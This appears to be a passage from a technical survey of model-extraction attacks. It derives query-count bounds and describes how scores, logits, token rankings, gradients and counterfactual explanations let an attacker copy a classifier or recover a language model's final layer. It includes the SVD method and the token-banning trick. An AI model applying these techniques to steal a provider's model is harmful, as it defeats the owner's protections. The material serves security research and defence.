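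The difference between selecting inputs and constructing them is even larger in high dimensions. In *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) prove that, for Gaussian data and halfspaces whose boundaries needn't pass through the origin, a pool-based learner needs roughly d/ε labels unless the pool is exponentially large in d. A passive learner needs the same number, up to logarithmic factors. Random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so finding one input with the rare label is little help in finding the next. The learner needs about d inputs with the rare label before their average points in the right direction, and finding each one takes about 1/p labels, where p is now the share of inputs with the rare label.

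With constructed queries, their algorithm needs about

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d · polylog(1/ε),

where "polylog" stands for some power of the logarithm. The first term pays for finding the rare label. In principle an attacker could avoid it by querying points very far from the data, much like the points on the larger circle. But natural inputs almost never lie there, so the target can behave differently in that region without any noticeable effect on its accuracy. Shafran and colleagues' example of a boundary that bends outside the range of real data is a target of this kind.

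An attacker may have an easier way to avoid the search. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the first term almost disappears if the learner starts with a few random examples of the rare label. A fraudster whose payments have already triggered the detector has examples of that label, though they may not be random.

### When the target is outside the class

The logarithmic counts assume that some function in the class matches the target perfectly. An attacker who looks for a halfspace when the target is a decision tree can at best find the halfspace that agrees with the tree most often. Learning theorists call this setting *agnostic learning*. They measure success by how much more often the copy errs than the best function in the class, which itself errs on a share ν (nu) of the inputs.

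Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote bounds for this case in terms of the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of labels. To come within ε of the best function, a passive learner needs on the order of d(ν + ε)/ε² labels, and an active one needs at least about dν²/ε² in the worst case. If ν is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, these bounds are 1,100d and 100d. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises them to 101,000d and 10,000d. The active learner's advantage is roughly tenfold in both examples, rather than exponential. Noise in the answers can also remove the exponential advantage when the attacker can't average it out, and some defences try to exploit this.

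*A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) gives an algorithm that never needs more labels than ordinary supervised learning, up to the usual form of the bounds, and needs exponentially fewer for some classes and distributions. Cruder strategies for choosing inputs lack this guarantee. If an attacker assumes the target is a halfspace, queries only near its estimated boundary, and later decides that the target is a decision tree, the labeled inputs may be a poor sample for training a tree.

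Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that, for neural networks, it is very hard to analyse how one answer changes the set of models that fit the answers so far. The query counts for halfspaces therefore can't be applied directly, and attackers rely on rules of thumb such as querying inputs the copy classifies with low confidence. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, access to data like the target's own mattered more than the strategy for choosing queries.

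### The price of checking the data

The guarantees of many fast query learners also hold only if the inputs follow an assumed distribution, such as uniformly random bits. A *testable learner* addresses this by taking random inputs from the real distribution and either outputting a function or rejecting the data. Any function it outputs must be nearly as good as the best in the class, and it must not reject data that follow the assumed distribution.

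*Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) proves that queries give a testable learner little advantage in computing time. If a testable learner with queries can learn a class in time t, then some agnostic learner can learn the same class under the same distribution from random examples alone, in time polynomial in t. So if problems like noisy parity take more than polynomial time to learn from random examples, as they seem to, they would also take a testable learner with queries more than polynomial time.

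The proof uses a testable learner with queries to tell whether the labels on random inputs follow some function in the class or are coin flips. Suppose Alice has such labeled inputs but no target model to query. She makes one up by flipping a coin for each input and remembering the result. She keeps only the examples whose labels match her own flips, passes them to the learner, and answers its queries with those flips.

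If the original labels were coin flips, the inputs Alice kept still have the assumed distribution, so the learner can't reject them, and the function it outputs is wrong about half the time on examples it hasn't seen. If the labels follow a function in the class, that function is right on every example she kept, so the learner must either output a function with low error or reject the data because her selection has distorted the distribution. Alice can distinguish either outcome from the first case, even though she answered the learner's queries at random. An earlier theorem converts any fast way to distinguish random labels from labels that follow a function in the class into a fast way to learn from random examples.

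Queries can still help with the narrower task of outputting a function from the class being learned. Some testable learners output a function outside the class, which doesn't help an attacker who wants a decision tree. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that learners with queries can output a halfspace for Gaussian data, or a decision tree for uniformly random bits, with the same amount of computation as learners that use random examples and output a function outside the class.

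Lange and Qiao's theorem also does not rule out a simple way to check a copy when the attacker knows that the target belongs to the class. She can run a fast query learner, compare the copy with the target on 300 natural inputs, and discard the copy if they disagree too often. Because the class contains a perfect copy, frequent disagreement means that something went wrong. If the target might lie outside the class, a disagreement rate of 10% is ambiguous, because the attacker may have assumed the wrong distribution or may already have the best copy the class allows.

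## What is the least number of queries that could suffice?

The attack in the last section copied a 64-feature linear classifier with 900 hard labels, but that doesn't rule out another attack that needs only 90. A lower limit has to hold for every possible attack, including those nobody has invented, and the simplest way to get one is with a counting argument.

Suppose the target could be any of N functions, and the service has A possible answers to each query. After q queries, the attacker has seen one of at most A^q sequences of answers. Choosing each input in the light of earlier answers doesn't add to this number, because the same answers always lead to the same next input. If N is larger than A^q, at least two of the functions produce the same sequence. The attacker then makes the same copy for both, and it is wrong for at least one of them. To be right every time, the attacker therefore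 needs A^q ≥ N. If b = log₂ A is the number of bits that one answer can carry, this means

q ≥ log₂(N) / b.

For example, if the toy spam filter's threshold can have only 1,024 values, identifying it takes ten bits. Each hard label gives at most one bit, so the attacker needs at least ten queries. Binary search achieves this minimum.

Letting the attacker fail occasionally barely reduces the minimum number of queries. Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, showed that for yes-or-no answers, an attacker who may fail with probability δ saves at most about log₂(1/(1 − δ)) queries, which is one query if the attacker may fail half the time.

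Counting parameters instead of bits suggests a minimum of one query per unknown number, which is reasonable if an answer is about as precise as a parameter. Jagielski and colleagues count this way for a network with d inputs and one layer of h hidden neurons. It has about dh weights, so they put the minimum on the order of dh queries, which is also what their weight-recovery attack uses. But a more precise answer can reveal several parameters at once. Suppose f(x) = a₀ + a₁x, where both parameters are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the query x = 1,000 returns 159,314, the attacker can read off a₁ = 159 and a₀ = 314. This works because the answer can carry about 20 bits, enough to distinguish a million pairs. If answers had unlimited digits, counting would give no useful limit.

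### Counting copies that are good enough

Many hypothesis classes contain infinitely many functions, and most attackers can tolerate a small error ε. The argument still works if we choose functions from the class so that any two differ by more than 2ε, and count only those. No copy can be within ε of two of them, since those two would then be within 2ε of each other, so each chosen function needs its own copy. The bound therefore holds with N replaced by M, the largest number of functions we can choose in this way, which is called the *packing number* of the class at distance 2ε.

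For the toy filter with evenly spread messages and ε = 0.01, 50 thresholds spaced 0.0201 apart fit between 0 and 1. Since log₂ 50 is about 5.6, the attacker needs at least six hard labels. Binary search took seven in the first section, but six are enough if the attacker guesses the middle of the final interval. That interval is 1/64 wide, so the error is below 0.8%.

Halfspaces through the origin correspond to points on a d-dimensional sphere, as in the last section. Keep choosing points more than 2ε apart until no more fit. Every point on the sphere is then within 2ε of a chosen one, so patches of radius 2ε around the chosen points cover the whole surface. Each patch covers at most a share (2ε)^(d−1) of it, so there must be at least (1/(2ε))^(d−1) patches. With hard labels, this gives

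q ≥ (d − 1) · log₂(1/(2ε)).

For 64 features and ε = 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 774 queries. Kulkarni and colleagues raise it to 838 by using the *covering number*, the smallest number of copies such that every function in the class is within ε of at least one. In the worst case, then, any attack on hard labels needs at least 838 queries, only about 7% fewer than the 900 used in the experiment.

The same holds for halfspaces in general, up to a constant factor. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (2016) gives an algorithm that needs on the order of d · log(1/ε) constructed queries when the answers contain no noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain the matching lower bound by noting that it takes that many bits to specify a halfspace to within ε.

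Kulkarni and colleagues also proved that the covering bound is always achievable if the learner can ask any yes-or-no question. The learner lists the copies in the cover, asks whether the first half of the list contains a good one, and keeps halving the list this way. A prediction service only returns the target's output for one input, so an attacker can't ask it questions about lists of functions. For halfspaces, single inputs divide the candidates almost as well as arbitrary questions do, but this isn't true of every class.

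### What a million parameters could hide

A target with 1 million 16-bit parameters holds 16 million bits, so it can encode at most 2^(16 million) functions. Suppose for now that each setting of the parameters gives a different function and that the target sorts inputs into 1,000 classes. A hard label carries at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, so the attacker needs at least about 1.6 million queries. If the service returns all 1,000 logits at 16 bits each, one answer carries up to 16,000 bits, and the bound drops to 1,000 queries.

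The true number of functions is smaller, partly because reordering or rescaling the neurons changes the parameters but not the function. Accounting for this barely lowers the bound. A network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 classes and one hidden layer of 500 neurons has about a million weights, or 16 million bits. The neurons have 500! orderings, or about 2^3,767, so reordering removes about 3,767 bits. Rescaling removes at most 16 bits per neuron, so the total reduction is less than 12,000 bits.

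Other duplicates may matter more. Many parameter settings give useless networks, such as one with a final bias so large that every input gets the same label. Many others give functions that differ by less than the attacker's tolerance. The attacker may also know how the owner trained the target. If she knew everything except a 64-bit seed, and training were otherwise perfectly repeatable, at most 2^64 candidates would remain. The bound for hard labels would then fall from 1.6 million queries to seven, although she might have to train an infeasible number of networks to use the answers.

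The bound can also be far too low, because it treats every possible answer as equally likely. The attacker learns little from an answer she can already predict. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, copies agreed with the target on about 93% of test images. A hard label from ten classes can carry 3.3 bits, but if the attacker can already predict it with 93% accuracy, it carries at most about 0.6 bits on average.

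Logits can be just as repetitive. In a ReLU network with 1,000 inputs, it normally takes 1,001 queries to determine the linear function within one linear region, and further queries there add almost no information. The counting bound for the entire network is 1,000 queries, which is fewer than this one region normally requires.

### Thirty neurons and 2⁸⁰ hiding places

Jagielski and colleagues prove that extraction can take far more queries than the counting bound. They construct small ReLU networks that output 0 unless k chosen input features all fall within secret ranges. If each feature can have p different values, extracting such a network takes on the order of p^k queries, even when the service returns logits.

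Each feature needs three hidden neurons. If the secret range for feature xᵢ runs from aᵢ to bᵢ and has its midpoint at mᵢ, the three neurons together compute

Tᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − aᵢ) − 2 · max(0, xᵢ − mᵢ) + max(0, xᵢ − bᵢ).

This is the same tent shape as in the subset-sum proof. It is 0 up to aᵢ, rises to (bᵢ − aᵢ)/2 at the midpoint, and falls back to 0 at bᵢ. Multiplying Tᵢ by 2/(bᵢ − aᵢ) gives a tent tᵢ with height 1. One last neuron combines the k tents:

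f(x) = max(0, t₁ + … + t_k − (k − 1)).

If any feature is outside its range, its tent is 0 and the other k − 1 tents add up to at most k − 1, so the output is 0. If every feature is at its midpoint, the output is 1. (The published proof leaves out the factor of 2. Its tents are only half as high, so for k ≥ 2 the network as printed outputs 0 everywhere. Restoring the factor repairs the proof.)

Jagielski and colleagues describe these networks as having width 3k and depth 2. They count a linear step followed by a non-linear one as a layer, so the 3k neurons that make the tents are one layer and the single neuron that combines them is the other. The depth is also two if only hidden layers are counted, because ordinary logits don't pass through a final max(0, ·).

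Because of the last neuron, when k = 10 the output is the same whether nine features are in their secret ranges or none are. Without that neuron, the output would rise whenever a single feature entered its range. For p = 256, the attacker could then try the 256 values of each feature in turn and find all ten ranges with at most 2,560 queries.

To prove the lower bound, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into p ranges, each centered on one of the p possible values. Choosing one range for each of the k features gives p^k networks, no two of which are non-zero on the same input. An opponent can answer queries without choosing a target network in advance, replying 0 as long as at least one network fits all the answers so far. Each 0 eliminates at most one network, the one that is non-zero at that input. After n queries at least p^k − n networks remain, so an attacker who must always be right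 needs at least p^k − 1 queries.

A pixel stored in 8 bits has 256 possible values. With k = 10, the network needs 30 neurons for its tents, and there are 256¹⁰ = 2⁸⁰ places to search, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. If the owner picks one at random, a billion queries have less than one chance in 10¹⁵ of finding it. The counting bound for the same family is only 80 bits, which would fit in five 16-bit answers, but nearly every answer is 0, and each 0 rules out only one place.

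The gap is smaller for less contrived classes. In Dasgupta's circle example, straight lines can label 1,000 inputs in 999,002 ways, so the counting bound is 20 hard labels, but a pool-based learner needs on the order of 1,000. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) covers *decision stumps*, which compare a single feature with a threshold. With d features and a pool of n inputs, the counting bound grows like log d + log n, while the worst-case number of labels needed grows like d + log n.

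### Why fidelity hardly suffers

A copy that outputs 0 everywhere agrees with each of the 2⁸⁰ networks on all but one of the 2⁸⁰ combinations of values for the ten features. An attacker can therefore get nearly perfect fidelity on uniformly random inputs without sending any queries, even though the copy isn't functionally equivalent to any of the networks.

Natural data aren't uniform, so the secret combination could be fairly common, but that would also make it easier to find. If an attacker has a supply of natural inputs, a behaviour can't be both hard to find and important for fidelity. Suppose a share r of natural inputs triggers the hidden behaviour. A copy that ignores it loses r in fidelity, and an attacker who sends natural inputs finds it after 1/r queries on average. If r is 1%, about 300 natural queries will reveal it with 95% probability. If r is one in a billion, the attacker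 will probably never see it, but the copy will still agree with the target on 99.9999999% of natural inputs.

Jagielski and colleagues make this point more generally. Natural inputs tend to lie close to a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible inputs, which makes fidelity on them much easier to achieve than functional equivalence. Nearly all possible grids of pixels look like static, and someone copying a photograph classifier usually doesn't care how it classifies them.

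Rare inputs can still matter a great deal. A fraud detector might approve any payment that has a particular code in its reference field. An attacker who found the code could steal money with it, yet leaving this rule out of the copy would not measurably reduce fidelity.

### Examples chosen by someone who knows the answer

In the hidden-behaviour networks, a single input would reveal the hidden behaviour, and the attacker needs more than one query only because they don't know which input it is. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) studied how many labelled examples it takes to identify a function when someone who knows the function chooses them. A *teaching sequence* for a function is a set of labelled inputs that fits that function and no other in the class. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the function that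 needs the most examples. The examples have to work for any learner whose guesses fit them, so the teacher and learner can't agree to encode the parameters in the choice of inputs.

The teaching dimension is also a lower bound on the number of queries needed to identify a target exactly. Once the attacker is certain of the target, it is the only function in the class that fits her queries and their answers. Those queries and answers therefore form a teaching sequence for the target, which must be at least as long as the shortest one.

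One of Goldman and Kearns's examples is the class of boxes on a grid, where an input is positive if every feature lies within its own range. The teacher shows two opposite corners of the box as positive examples. For each corner, she adds the neighbouring point just outside the box in each of the d dimensions as a negative example. That makes 2 + 2d examples, or 22 in ten dimensions, and some boxes can't be taught with fewer.

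The attacker's task is much harder, because the box may be a single point. The table compares the bounds with the number of queries actually needed for ten features of 256 values each, if the attacker sees only whether the output is positive.

| Class | Counting bound | Teaching dimension | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-behaviour networks | 80 | 1 | 2⁸⁰ − 1 |
| The same, plus a network that always outputs 0 | 81 | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁸⁰ |
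| Boxes | 151 | 22 | at least 2⁸⁰ − 1 |

A single positive example eliminates almost all of the queries needed to extract a box. Starting from a point inside the box, the attacker can find each of its 20 faces by binary search in at most eight queries, for a total of at most 160. This is an extreme case of the benefit Diakonikolas and colleagues found in giving a learner a few examples of the rare label.

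The middle row shows why the teaching dimension is an unreliable guide to the number of queries. Adding one network raises it from 1 to 2⁸⁰, because a teacher can prove that nothing is hidden only by showing every place where something could be. Yet the attacker needs just one more query. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever the teaching dimension is as large as it can be, one less than the number of functions, removing a suitable function brings it down to 1.

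Their measure considers only functions in the class. Hegedüs introduced the *extended teaching dimension*, which also considers labellings that no function in the class produces. For each labelling h of the inputs, there is a smallest number of inputs one has to check before at most one function in the class still agrees with h. The extended teaching dimension E is the largest such number over all h. For the hidden-behaviour networks, the all-zero labelling gives E = 2⁸⁰ − 1, even when no network in the class outputs 0 everywhere. *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension* credits Hegedüs with showing that this measure characterises which classes are learnable from membership queries.

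An attacker needs at least E queries in the worst case, because an opponent can answer according to the worst h until no more than one function fits. For a finite class of N functions, E · log₂ N hard labels are enough. The attacker takes h to be the majority vote of the functions that still fit, and queries the inputs that test h, at most E of them. If all the answers match the majority, at most one function is left. If an answer goes against the majority, it eliminates at least half of the remaining functions, and she repeats this with the rest. She can halve N functions at most log₂ N times before only one remains.

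For a finite class, E therefore determines the number of hard labels to within a factor of log₂ N, which is 80 for the hidden-behaviour networks. Infinite classes and approximate copies are harder to analyse. Wang and Dughmi tried and rejected an extension of the teaching dimension for these cases, which is the rule described in the last section.

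## How much do scores and logits give away beyond labels?

A hard label from a two-class model carries at most one bit, while a score printed to 16 digits can carry about 50. Logistic regression is the clearest example of how an attacker can use those digits.

*Logistic regression* is a linear classifier that returns a score. It computes w · x + b, where w is a list of d weights and b is the bias, and turns the result t into the probability of the positive class:

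σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

This step can be undone. If the service returns a score p, the number that went in was ln(p / (1 − p)), so every answer gives the attacker one linear equation:

w · x + b = ln(p / (1 − p)).

An attacker can solve for the d + 1 unknowns with d + 1 suitable inputs. For example, a target with two features might have weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. The table shows its answers to three queries, first with full scores (printed to three decimals) and then with scores rounded to two decimals.

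| Input | Full score | w · x + b | Rounded score | w · x + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.490 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 2.442 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | 0.38 | −0.490 |

The first row gives the bias. Subtracting it from the other two rows gives the weights, 2 and −1. With rounded scores, the attacker gets a bias of about 0.49 and weights of about 1.95 and −0.98. All three are too small by nearly the same factor, so the boundary between the classes turns by less than a tenth of a degree and almost every label stays the same.

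Rounding causes larger errors when the model is confident. Changing p by 0.005 changes the recovered number by about 0.005 / (p(1 − p)), which is 0.02 when p is near 0.5 and 0.07 when p is 0.92. For the input (3, 0), the score is 0.998, which rounds to 1.00 and gives no usable equation. The attacker should therefore choose inputs near the boundary, and can send extra ones to average out the errors.

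### Equation solving on real services

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied logistic regressions in this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same labels as the target on every tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than 10⁻⁹. At Google's lowest price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, each attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries needed depends only on the number of features, so a larger training set doesn't make a model more expensive to copy.

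With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and softmax combines the results. Tramèr and colleagues solved the resulting equations numerically. For a census model with five classes, 105 features and 530 parameters, 265 queries gave 99.96% agreement and 530 gave 100%. In exact arithmetic, 106 queries would have been enough, because dividing one score by another cancels the sum in the softmax formula, and the logarithm of the ratio is again linear in the unknowns, now the differences between the two classes' weights.

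To copy a neural network, the attacker has to fit another network to its scores by gradient descent, which can settle on a solution that is close but wrong. Copying a network with 2,225 parameters to 99.96% agreement took 11,125 queries.

The same researchers also attacked their models using hard labels alone. The table gives average query counts and the agreement they achieved.

| Target | With scores | With hard labels |
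|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, 100% | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, 99.16% |

These comparisons make scores look somewhat more valuable than they are, because better attacks on labels came later. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a 64-feature classifier with 900 hard labels. With scores, it would have taken 65 queries, about 14 times fewer. No attack on labels could do much better at that accuracy, since the lower bound in the last section was 838. But the advantage of scores grows with the accuracy required. Making the copy ten times more precise takes about 200 more queries with labels and no more with scores, until the number of digits in the scores limits the precision.

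### Rounding the scores

In 2016 Amazon returned scores with 16 significant digits, and BigML, another prediction service, returned them with five decimal places. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attacks on multi-class regressions with the scores rounded. Rounding to four or five decimal places did not weaken the attacks. Rounding to two or three did, but they still did far better than the label-only attack did with the same number of queries.

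Attacks on decision trees are more sensitive to rounding, because the attacker uses the scores to identify leaves. A tree gives the same score to every input that reaches the same leaf, so the score doesn't show how close an input is to a boundary. But if each leaf has a different score, the attacker can change one feature at a time and watch for the score to change, which reveals the test that separates two leaves. Rounding gives several leaves the same score, so the attacker can't tell them apart. For most of the trees Tramèr and colleagues tested, three or four decimals were already too few for the attack to work well.

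Rounding should also be a bigger obstacle for attacks that recover a network's weights by comparing its outputs on two nearly identical inputs. If the service rounds to two decimals, the two outputs will usually be the same. The weight-recovery attack by Jagielski and colleagues assumes 64-bit logits for this reason.

### One sampled label, its probability, or all of them

Equation solving works because the target has few parameters. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) studies how much can be learned from each kind of answer when the target has no structure. The target is a table that lists a probability for every combination of S possible inputs and A possible labels.

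The learner receives n random inputs. For each one, the target samples a label from its own probabilities, much as a chat service samples a token. (The hard labels discussed so far are always the most likely ones.) The error is the total variation distance between the copy's and the target's probabilities, averaged over inputs. The last column shows roughly how many examples are needed to reduce this error to 0.01 with 100 inputs and 1,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

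| What the learner sees | Worst-case error | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled label | √(SA/n) | 1 billion |
| The label and its probability | SA/n | 10 million |
| The probabilities of all labels | S/n | 10,000 |

Zhao and Zhu prove that no learner can beat these rates in the worst case, and that suitable learners achieve them.

With sampled labels alone, the learner has to estimate each probability by counting. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.665, a hundred samples will contain about 66 "cat" labels, give or take five. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

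If each label comes with its probability, the learner only has to see "cat" once to know that its probability is exactly 0.665. All the remaining error comes from labels that haven't appeared yet, which are mostly rare and account for little of the total probability. The error now falls as 1/n.

If every answer contains all the probabilities, one query is enough to copy the model's behavior on that input. Errors then come only from inputs that haven't come up yet, so the number of labels no longer matters. An attacker who can choose the inputs can make a perfect copy by querying each of the 100 inputs once.

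Extra information can also make the copy wrong if the attacker uses it carelessly. At the middle level, an easy mistake is to weight each example's cross-entropy loss by the probability that came with it. Likely labels already turn up more often in the sample, so this counts their probability twice, and the copy learns the squares of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. For a target that gives cat, fox and dog 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the copy would converge to 0.867, 0.118 and 0.016, however many examples it was trained on. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so an attacker who checked only the top label wouldn't notice. Zhao and Zhu avoid the problem by minimising the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities on the labels that appeared.

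Worst-case targets become harder as n grows, but a fixed target can be much easier. If every input and every label has at least some fixed probability, the error at the two more informative levels eventually shrinks exponentially. If the target is nearly certain of every answer, sampled labels alone give an error proportional to 1/n, because little is left to estimate by counting.

### Five scores or a thousand

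In practice, hiding scores has sometimes made almost no difference. Jagielski and colleagues copied the classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs, first with the service returning scores for all 1,000 classes and then with it returning only the top five. With 1.3 million queries, the restriction lowered the larger copy's top-5 accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points and its fidelity by 0.39.

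Hiding 995 of 1,000 scores gave the owner essentially no protection from theft in six comparisons with different networks, amounts of data and training methods. In four of them, the copies that saw only five scores were slightly more accurate than those that saw all 1,000. The largest difference in accuracy was 0.26 percentage points, and the largest in fidelity was 0.62, in favour of all the scores.

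This 2019 experiment fits the result of Shafran and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 and MNLI copies learned about as well from hard labels as from full scores. It seems to conflict with Zhao and Zhu's theorem, in which the same step can save a factor of 1,000, but there are several possible explanations. The classifier nearly always put the correct class among its top five, so those five scores probably contained most of the probability. A neural network also applies what it learns from one image to similar ones, whereas Zhao and Zhu's learner treats every input separately. Finally, the experiments scored the copies on their labels, which can be right even when the probabilities are inaccurate.

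The value of scores depends on the attacker's goal. They help greatly in recovering the exact weights of a simple model or the probabilities of an uncertain one, but an attacker who wants an accurate image classifier can often do without them.

### The last layer of a language model

Language models are too large for anyone to solve for all their parameters in this way, but their logits still expose one part. The last step of a typical model takes a list of d numbers, called the *hidden state* h, and multiplies it by a matrix W that has one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

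logits = W h.

The *hidden dimension* d is much smaller than v. The open model Olmo 3 8B, for instance, has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens. Its 100,352 logits are far from independent, since 4,096 numbers determine them all.

Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third logit is then always the sum of the first two. A hidden state of (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 1 and 3, and (1, 4) gives 1, 4 and 5. The logits for every prompt therefore lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. An attacker who collects logits from many prompts will find only two independent directions and learn that the hidden dimension is 2.

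For a real model, the attacker sends somewhat more than d prompts, stacks the logit vectors into a matrix and computes its *singular value decomposition*. This finds a set of perpendicular directions and measures how much the logit vectors vary along each. Because of rounding, none of these measurements is exactly zero, but they drop sharply after the d-th, which reveals d. The first d directions span the same space as the columns of W.

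The attacker can recover the final layer W only up to an invertible linear transformation, because for any invertible d × d matrix M, a model with final layer WM and hidden state M⁻¹h produces exactly the same logits. This is a larger version of the rescaling problem in ReLU networks. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to reduce the ambiguity. Many models normalise the hidden state just before the last step, which places it on a sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid leaves only rotations and reflections undetermined.

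A service that returns the scores of all tokens exposes nearly as much as one that returns logits, because the scores determine the logits except for a constant added to all of them. The attacker can cancel this constant by subtracting one token's logit from all the others.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than $20, they extracted the final layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to such symmetries, and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000. All three models are now old, and the attack never produced a working copy of any of them, because the final layer can't generate text without the many layers that compute the hidden state.

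### Rankings without numbers

Access to token probabilities has since become rare. A service might still reveal the order of the tokens, from most to least likely, without any numbers. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that full rankings are enough to approximate the final layer.

A small hidden dimension restricts the possible rankings as well as the logits. Seven tokens can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but a random final layer with a hidden dimension of 3 could produce only 352 of them. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" have similar rows in W, they rise and fall in the rankings together, so an attacker with many rankings can estimate how strongly each pair of tokens is related. The attacker otherwise uses the same method as for logits, replacing each token's logit with its position in the ranking, and the singular values again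 drop after the d-th.

Finlayson and colleagues prove that the method recovers the space spanned by W's columns as the number of rankings grows without limit. The proof assumes that hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution and that every token's logit varies by the same amount across prompts. In Pythia 70M, a small open model, the assumption about logits held well for most tokens, but the Gaussian assumption was only a rough approximation. The attack still worked fairly well on the model's real hidden states and improved with more rankings.

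The recovered layer approximates the true one well, but almost none of the rankings it can produce are possible for the true model. Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is at least as hard as any NP problem. In a small test with 128 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64, they could rarely fit more than 50 rankings at once. With 48 rankings, three of five attempts succeeded, but the fitted matrices could produce none of 2,000 further rankings from the target model.

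Showing only the top-ranked tokens blocks the attack. Finlayson and colleagues tested whether the layer recovered from the top k tokens matched the target model's final layer more closely than did that of a sibling model, which had the same design and nearly the same training data. For Pythia 70M, the recovered layer was the closer match only when k passed about 16,000, out of 50,304 tokens. For Olmo 3 8B, it was still the worse match at k = 4,096. A service that shows the top five tokens reveals far fewer than either number. These results apply to one attack, and a better one might need fewer tokens.

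The limit on k also fails if customers can ban tokens from the answer. An attacker can ask for the top token, ban it, and repeat until they have the whole ranking. But this takes about 50,000 queries for one ranking from Pythia 70M. Collecting the 65,536 rankings used in one of the experiments would take over three billion queries.

### Gradients as answers

Some services return an explanation with each prediction because customers want to know the reason for it. One common explanation for an image classifier is a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the output with respect to the input, meaning how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

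For a linear model w · x, the gradient is w, so one explanation reveals all the weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Consider

f(x) = 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − 3x₂).

At (4, 1) both neurons are active, and the gradient is 2 · (1, 1) − (1, −3) = (1, 5). At (2, 1) only the first neuron is active, and the gradient is (2, 2). The two gradients differ by (1, −3), the second neuron's weight vector.

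The attack repeats this step along a random line through the input space, using binary search to find each place where the gradient changes. If the two points on either side are close enough together, only one neuron has switched, and the difference in gradients equals that neuron's weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. The difference doesn't show on which side the neuron is active, so the attack queries the network at 2h more points, where h is the number of hidden neurons, and solves a system of linear equations to determine the signs.

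In total this takes on the order of h · log h queries, regardless of the number of inputs d. The proof assumes that the neurons have no biases and that their weight vectors are linearly independent, so the hidden layer can't be wider than the input. Milli and colleagues compare this query count with about dh, the parameter count from the last section, for an attacker who sees only outputs. The comparison makes sense because such an attacker can estimate a gradient from d + 1 precise outputs at neighbouring points, so being given the gradient just saves her queries.

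*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, cites an experiment by Milli and colleagues in which a copy of a handwritten-digit classifier reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Each gradient contains 784 numbers, one per pixel, so the attacker still received thousands of numbers from the 10 queries. The survey also describes MEGEX, a data-free attack that reads gradients directly from the explanations. The attack by Truong and colleagues had to estimate gradients with extra queries, which partly explains why it needed 20 million queries.

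### Counterfactuals as answers

A bank that rejects a loan application may tell the applicant what would have changed the decision, such as an income $4,000 higher. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, the smallest change to the input that gets the other label. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one such explanation can be enough to copy a linear classifier. They note that regulation often favours linear models in banking because they are easy to interpret, and lenders are also likely to be asked for explanations.

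The number of queries needed depends on how the service measures the size of a change. Suppose it uses straight-line distance, and the target is the classifier from the start of this section, whose boundary is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0. For the input (1, 0), the nearest point on the boundary is (0, 0.5). The shortest route to a flat boundary is always perpendicular to it, so the change, (−1, 0.5), is parallel to the weight vector. The attacker can work out the whole boundary from this direction and the one point on it. The label of (1, 0) shows which side is positive.

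The same holds for any mathematically smooth distance measure. If the service instead measures distance by adding up the sizes of the changes to each feature, the smallest change that reaches the boundary usually alters only the feature with the largest weight. For the input (1, 0), the service would return (−0.25, 0), which gives the attacker one point on the boundary but not the boundary's direction. A second query at (0, 1) returns (0.25, 1), and the two points determine the line. In general, Otto and colleagues prove that d + 1 such counterfactuals, the same number as for scores, are enough if the first query isn't already on the boundary.

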